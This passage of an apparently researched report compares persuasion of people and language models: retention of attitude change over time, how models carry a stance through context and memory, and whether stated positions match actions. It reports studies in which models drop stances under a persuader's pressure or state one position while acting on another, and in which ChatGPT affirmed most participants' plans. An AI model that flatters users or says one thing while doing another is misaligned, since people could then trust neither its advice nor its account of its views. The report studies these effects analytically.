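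An ordinary model still predicted people's final beliefs reasonably well. In another test, Moore and colleagues gave simulated participants the starting beliefs of real ones and compared the two after the conversation. The ordinary model's average error across the claim and several related beliefs was 14.5 points, compared with 15.1 points when the prediction came from other people with similar starting beliefs. A model can therefore predict people's final ratings about as well as other people's ratings do, but still be a poor test of an argument because of how it responds to empty repetition.

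Repetition also affects people, although Moore and colleagues didn't test the repeated sentence on them. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, an effect called illusory truth. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,000 people and on 1,000 simulated participants run on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The statements included "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" and "Harrison and Harrison Ltd make pipe organs".

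People and GPT-3 first rated some statements for qualities such as interest or importance. They then rated the truth of a list that mixed those statements with new ones. GPT-3 does not retain information between prompts, so its second prompt included a record of its earlier ratings. Earlier exposure raised truth ratings on a six-point scale by 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, or about 5 and 11 points on a 0–100 scale. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so GPT-3 may not have been more susceptible. For both, the effect disappeared when they had already judged whether the statement was true.

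In a second experiment, Griffin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a news story about falling purchasing power that an earlier study had shown to 7,286 people in 15 countries. Some versions of the story blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Each simulated participant had a nationality, political views and other traits, and rated their agreement with the story on a seven-point scale.

| | Effect on people | Effect on GPT-3 |
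|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| Blaming immigrants | −0.12 | −0.93 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 1.37 | 0.72 |

GPT-3 reproduced the surprising result that blaming immigrants made the story less convincing. Griffin and colleagues considered this impressive and concluded that models could help researchers study influence much as mice help them study drugs. But the effects on GPT-3 were six to eight times as large as those on people. GPT-3's ratings also varied less than people's, so standardising the effects would exaggerate the difference further. Cohen's d for blaming politicians would be about 0.06 for people and 0.66 for GPT-3, roughly 11 times as large. A simulated participant's response can therefore move in the same direction as people's but by a very different amount.

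### Whose position is it?

Nearly all of these experiments gave the model someone else's position to start from. On ChangeMyView, the models adopted a stranger's opinion, and in the survey by Pohl and colleagues they adopted a participant's rating. A model that gives up such a position is either predicting that the person would change their mind or playing the person badly, so its own stance hasn't necessarily changed.

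An assigned position can also hide the model's own stance without removing its influence. Moore and colleagues gave one simulated participant a rating of 1 for the claim that felons should regain the right to vote, and a persuader who supported the claim raised it to 93. When they started the rating at 99 and the persuader opposed the claim, it didn't change. One explanation is that the model's own stance supports voting rights for felons, so the first persuader was moving it back towards that stance. Across 27 claims, the ordinary model's movement differed by an average of 15 points between matched conversations for and against the same claim.

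If a model tends to drift from an assigned position back to its own view, its movement after an argument combines that drift with the effect of persuasion. A researcher could estimate the drift by asking the model for its own rating before assigning one, and by measuring how far it moves from the assigned rating when nobody argues with it.

None of these studies used the same questions to test arguments against both the stances models had chosen and the attitudes people already held. The experiment on illusory truth comes closest, because GPT-3 rated the statements without being given a persona. But it involved no arguments, and people don't generally hold attitudes about obscure facts, such as those about aqueducts. In the debates run by Geng and colleagues, the models started from positions they had chosen, but no people took part.

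## How long the change lasts and whether behaviour follows

Nearly all the figures so far describe answers that people and models gave within minutes of the persuasion. When researchers question people again a month or more later, much of the change in attitude has often disappeared. A model's new stance depends on whether the arguments, or some record of them, are still in the context window, so it doesn't fade with time in the same way.

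### How much people keep

The retention share compares a later effect with the immediate one:

retention share = effect at follow-up ÷ effect measured immediately

The retention share is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect, with each effect measured as the difference from a control group. If a conversation raises support for a policy by 10 points and 4 points of that effect remain a month later, the retention share is 40%. Both effects should come from the same people, because those who answer a second survey may differ from those who don't. The share is unreliable when the immediate effect is small. An immediate effect of 1 point that by chance measures 2 points at follow-up would count as 200% retention.

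Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after their first 2025 experiment. Of the initial change in attitudes, 36% remained after conversations with GPT-4o about ten policies from opinion polls, and 42% remained after conversations that covered a much longer list of issues.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up with the people who had discussed British policies with AI models, debaters, canvassers or members of the public. Of the 4,055 participants, 2,782 rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of the AI models had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so 14% of it remained. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), so 5% remained. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. People who had talked with an AI were as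 likely to return as those who had talked with a person.

The follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effects faded faster, though there was some reason to expect it. Attitudes tend to fade sooner when people haven't examined the arguments carefully, and the AI's long, rapid messages may have left little time to think of objections. The follow-up doesn't establish that AI persuasion lasts better either, because the intervals are compatible with both kinds of persuader retaining about 26% of their initial effect.

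### Why a half-life is misleading

If an effect decays exponentially, it loses the same fraction of its remaining size every day. Its half-life is then

half-life = delay × ln 2 ÷ (−ln(retention share))

If 36% of the attitude change remains after 30 days, its half-life is about 20 days (30 × 0.693 ÷ 1.022), assuming exponential decay. If 42% remains, the half-life is about 24 days.

The longer follow-up doesn't fit these figures. With a half-life of 24 days, less than 0.02% of an effect would remain after ten months, so the AI's 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.002. Even if everyone had answered after five months, the remaining effect would be 0.2 points, below the confidence interval. The effect probably fades quickly at first and then much more slowly, although the two experiments used different models and policies.

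More than one pattern could produce this result. For example, 14% of the effect might never fade while the rest decays exponentially with a half-life of about 17 days, which would leave 39% of the total after a month. Or people might differ, with most returning to their old view within weeks and a few keeping the new one for good. We can't tell these possibilities apart with only one follow-up in each experiment, so we can't safely predict the effect after a year from the share that remains after a month.

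Some changes have lasted better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that the effect of their conversations on conspiracy beliefs had not shrunk after two months. Broockman and Kalla's doorstep conversations about transgender people still had an effect after three months. This may be because people keep hearing arguments about public policy from the news and friends, but seldom hear a new case for the conspiracy theory they have given up.

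### Fading and catching up

The canvassers in Ohio won support in August that had disappeared by election day. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern when they pooled earlier experiments, and in four studies that varied the dates of both the contact and the survey. They argue that an early message can give voters new information or draw their attention to something they already know, but that news coverage removes both advantages as the campaign goes on. They therefore predict that early effects will fade before a general election, but only that they may fade before a primary or a ballot measure, where voters have no party label to guide them.

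An effect can also disappear without anyone changing back. Suppose a canvass raises support from 50% to 56% in August, and by November the news has raised support to 56% among voters the canvassers never visited. The effect has fallen from 6 points to zero, and the retention share is therefore zero, even though the voters who talked to a canvasser have kept their new opinion. Researchers have to report both groups' averages, as well as the difference between them, to show whether the canvassed voters changed back or the other voters caught up.

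### Effects that grow

Persuasion sometimes appears to strengthen over time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and found that it affected their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people discount a message from a source they distrust, but later remember the arguments without connecting them to the source.

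*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets, most of them from American university students. The first delayed test came an average of 18 days after the message. The table shows how much agreement with the message changed over the delay, in standard deviations.

| What people received | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to accept it, such as a credible source | −0.21 or −0.23, depending on the statistical model |
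| A message with a reason to doubt it, such as an untrustworthy source | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

Messages that people had reason to doubt kept their effect, but messages from credible sources lost part of it. Agreement also rose by 0.08 among people who had received no message, so the increase isn't evidence of delayed persuasion. Kumkale and Albarracín did find clearer increases, but only when the arguments were strong and the reason for doubt was strong enough to suppress their effect at first. The increases were also clearer when people learned the reason for doubt after the message and were able and willing to think about the arguments.

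A fall of 0.21 standard deviations doesn't show what share of the effect remained, because that depends on how large the effect was at first. Compared with people who received no message, the effect of credible sources fell by 0.29 standard deviations. That would leave 52% of an initial effect of 0.6, but only 28% of an initial effect of 0.4.

These results matter for comparisons between persuaders whom people trust to different degrees. Ballot and colleagues' chatbot, for example, persuaded people more when it was labelled as human than when it was labelled as AI. If the AI label gives people a reason to doubt what the chatbot says, that gap might shrink within a few weeks.

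### What carries a model's new stance

Geng and colleagues write a change of stance as

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

where x is the question, y is the answer, c is the text that has accumulated in the context window and ∅ means that there is no such text. The model's parameters are the same on both sides of the arrow. If c disappears, the probabilities return to what they were before. In a new conversation without c, the retention share is therefore zero, however good the arguments were.

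If someone reopens a conversation with a model after ten months, the model receives the same text as before and gives each answer the same probability, so the retention share is 100%. This assumes that the company hasn't replaced the model or shortened the conversation in the meantime.

Geng and colleagues didn't measure how long the changes last, but they are concerned about assistants with memory, which save material from one conversation and add it to the context window of another. They imagine a user who notices an assistant's position on moral questions drifting over many sessions.

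How much of a change survives would depend on what the memory stores. A full transcript would bring back all the arguments, while a short summary might bring back very little. Consistent with this, Geng and colleagues found that models changed fewer answers when research tools left them with excerpts and summaries instead of long texts.

A note that records only the model's conclusion could still have a strong effect. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was much less likely to change an answer when its earlier answer was visible. If a note in memory has a similar effect, a model could keep a new stance after losing access to all the arguments that produced it.

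Training is the other way a change can outlast a conversation. If a company trains a later model on conversations in which an earlier one changed its stance, the change could become part of the later model's parameters and affect its answers to people who had never seen the arguments. Training sets are so large that a single conversation would probably make very little difference, but many similar ones might matter.

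### Days and turns

A month gives a person time to forget an argument, hear the other side and talk it over with friends. For a model that nobody is using, nothing happens in a month. The closest equivalent to a delay is more text. Researchers could argue with a model, spend some turns on unrelated tasks such as recipes or spreadsheets, and ask the question again. The retention share after k unrelated turns would be

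R(k) = (A_k − N_k) ÷ (A_0 − N_0)

where A is the average rating after the argument and N the average after a neutral conversation of the same length. The subscript gives the number of unrelated turns that follow. Suppose the model rates a policy at 70 after a neutral conversation and at 50 after the argument, an effect of 20 points. After 20 unrelated turns, the ratings are 68 and 60, so an effect of 8 points remains and R(20) is 40%.

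The model's 40% is close to the share that people kept after a month, but the two figures measure different things. The model's figure measures how much the argument still influences it when more recent text follows. A person who talked about recipes for 20 turns would probably keep nearly all of the change, because perhaps only half an hour would have passed.

Psychologists sometimes use gaps of this kind. *The continued influence effect and situation models* concerns people's tendency to keep relying on information after someone has retracted it. Before the final test, participants spent 45 minutes on filler tasks, such as checking simple sums and reading paragraphs from *The Great Gatsby*. This was meant to let the immediate influence of the source's credibility wear off. Researchers could give people and models the same filler tasks, which would at least match what happens between the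 two questions. However, the model would still have every word of the argument available, while people would have to rely on memory.

Other gaps would test other things, as the table shows.

| What happens before the second question | What the model can still use | What the retention share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated turns in the same conversation | All the arguments, further back in the text | The influence of older text on the answer |
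| Software shortens the conversation | A summary of the arguments | How much of the change survives the summary |
| A new conversation starts, with memory | Whatever the system has stored | The memory system and the model together |
| A new conversation starts, without memory | Nothing from the first conversation | No persistence, so the share is zero apart from chance |
| A company trains the model on the conversation | Altered parameters | Lasting change in the model itself |

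Asking the question immediately can affect the model's later answer, because its new answer stays in the context window and may make it less likely to change again. To avoid this, researchers can copy the conversation, ask the question immediately in one copy, and add the unrelated turns to the other before asking. With people, researchers can ask half of the participants immediately and the other half later.

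### Saying, accepting and acting

Someone who says "you've convinced me" may only want to end the argument. In 1958, the psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways that people accept influence. In compliance, they go along with someone to gain approval or avoid trouble. In identification, they adopt a view because it is part of a relationship they care about. In internalisation, they accept an idea because it fits their own values. Compliance should appear mainly when the other person can see the response, whereas an internalised idea should also affect what people say in private. Even sincere agreement may not change behaviour, since people can believe that a charity deserves money without donating to it.

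An anonymous survey months later is a reasonable test of whether people were only complying, because the persuader is no longer present. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please the researchers cannot easily explain an effect that lasts this long. This supports the view that some people accepted the AI's position, although only a seventh of the effect remained.

The same test doesn't work for models, because removing the persuader from the context window normally removes the arguments too. The model's answer would then revert whether it had complied or been convinced. Researchers could instead put the same arguments into a new conversation as an unsigned text and ask for the model's view. If its stance moved as far as it had in the debate, the arguments alone could explain the change. If it moved much less, pressure from the persuader probably caused part of the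 original change.

### Models' actions

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models act on their new positions. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might not pick a vegan restaurant when asked to book a table. The researchers either asked a model what it would do or gave it a task with several simulated tools, each fitting one side of the question. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged which side the action supported. The table gives the percentages of stated positions and actions that changed.

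| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions | Research: stated | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
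| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |

In the debates, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude in 24.9%, but they changed their actions about equally often (40.6% and 40.0%). If both measures cover the same cases, GPT-5 changed its stated position without changing its action in at least 14% of them, and Claude changed its action without changing its stated position in at least 15%.

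The true mismatch could be much larger, because these totals don't show whether answers and actions changed on the same questions. GPT-5's 54.7% and 40.6% add up to less than 100%, so it's possible that its answers and actions never changed together. The paper's abstract describes the changes in behaviour as aligned with the changes in stated belief, but the results section calls the two partly misaligned, which fits the figures better.

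Some of the actions may have changed for reasons unrelated to persuasion. GPT-5's stated positions changed far less often after research than after reading, yet its actions changed almost equally often (9.9% and 10.1%). When another model tried to persuade it, the share of its actions that changed stayed between 40.0% and 43.9% across all six kinds of conversation, while its flip rate for stated positions varied much more. A rate that hardly depends on what the model has read or heard could largely reflect how often its actions change without any persuasion.

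Judging errors could add to that baseline. If GPT-5-mini misjudged one action in ten at random, an action that never changed would appear to change in 18% of cases. Without a control condition, nobody can subtract the baseline.

But two results suggest that actions respond to persuasion to some extent. GPT-5's and Claude's actions changed more often as the one-sided conversations grew from two rounds to ten, and a constant baseline can't explain that increase. Conservative texts also raised the share of GPT-5's actions that supported the conservative side by 5.4 percentage points, not much less than the 7.2-point rise in its conservative answers. Random changes would mostly cancel out in a net figure. However, progressive texts moved GPT-5's actions by only 0.2 points.

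"Action" here also covers both a model saying what it would do and a model choosing a tool. Saying what it would do is only another answer, while choosing a tool is closer to what an assistant does when it books a table or sends an email, although the tools in the experiment had no real effects.

### People's donations

People can be tested on actions that cost them money. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment (2026), 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, while a control group chatted about a non-political topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

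Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations from a £1 bonus by an average of 21.3 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking with Claude than with a canvasser, and those who donated also gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

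The effect on donations thus faded much as effects on attitudes do, but the charity kept the money from the first round. A retention share of zero means that people no longer behave differently, but what they did while the effect lasted isn't undone. Similarly, if persuasion reaches someone the day before an election, its effect only has to last until they vote.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect of advice on donations. Participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a control group decided without advice. The average donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences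 was statistically significant.

The published test implies that the AI's advice changed donations by somewhere between a fall of about £10 and a rise of about £1, so it is stronger evidence against an increase than against a decrease. An effect as large as Claude's would have been a rise of about £21. Participants nevertheless rated the AI's advice 0.91 standard deviations more convincing than the human advice. People's ratings of how convincing they found a conversation are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

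The results probably differ largely because the advisers had different instructions. Claude was told to raise money, while ChatGPT was told only to discuss the decision and stay on topic, which isn't persuasion in the usual sense. ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The AI and human advisers who suggested an amount also suggested similar amounts, averaging £36.70 and £35.90. The stakes differed too, since £1 is easier to give away than £97, although participants had only a chance of winning the £97.

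The experiment by Maier and colleagues also shows that a model's recommendation can depend heavily on the conversation. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly for its decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The average amount it suggested to participants was about £60 lower, although nobody had been instructed to argue it out of giving everything away. The direct answers alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the advice people received.

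Attitudes and actions may also respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour. Conversations packed with information, which changed attitudes most in their own experiments, did less to make people take political action. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points and donations by 6.6 pence in the pound, but those units aren't comparable, so the similar numbers don't show whether attitudes and actions respond to the same arguments.

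### Inside the model

Researchers have to infer a person's private acceptance from what the person says and does, but they can also examine the internal activity that produces a model's answer. Geng and colleagues suggest that a model's stated positions reflect its internal representations, while its actions also depend on the task and on safety constraints. But they measured only answers and actions, and leave internal representations to future research.

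Dies and colleagues used a classifier to estimate models' beliefs from their internal activity. The less stable beliefs usually moved more under challenge, so a model's internal activity before an argument helps to predict what it will say afterwards. This evidence is indirect, because it doesn't show that the internal estimate moves along with the answer.

To test that, researchers could apply such a classifier before and after an argument, and again after a neutral conversation. If the model's answer changed but the internal estimate did not, the model would look more like someone who complies without accepting. A shift in both would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might be detecting that the conversation now contains a case against the statement, whether or not the model accepted it. Researchers could check this by having the model read the same arguments and then summarise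 them or play a character who believes them. If the internal estimate shifted just as far in those cases, the original shift would not be evidence that the argument had convinced the model.
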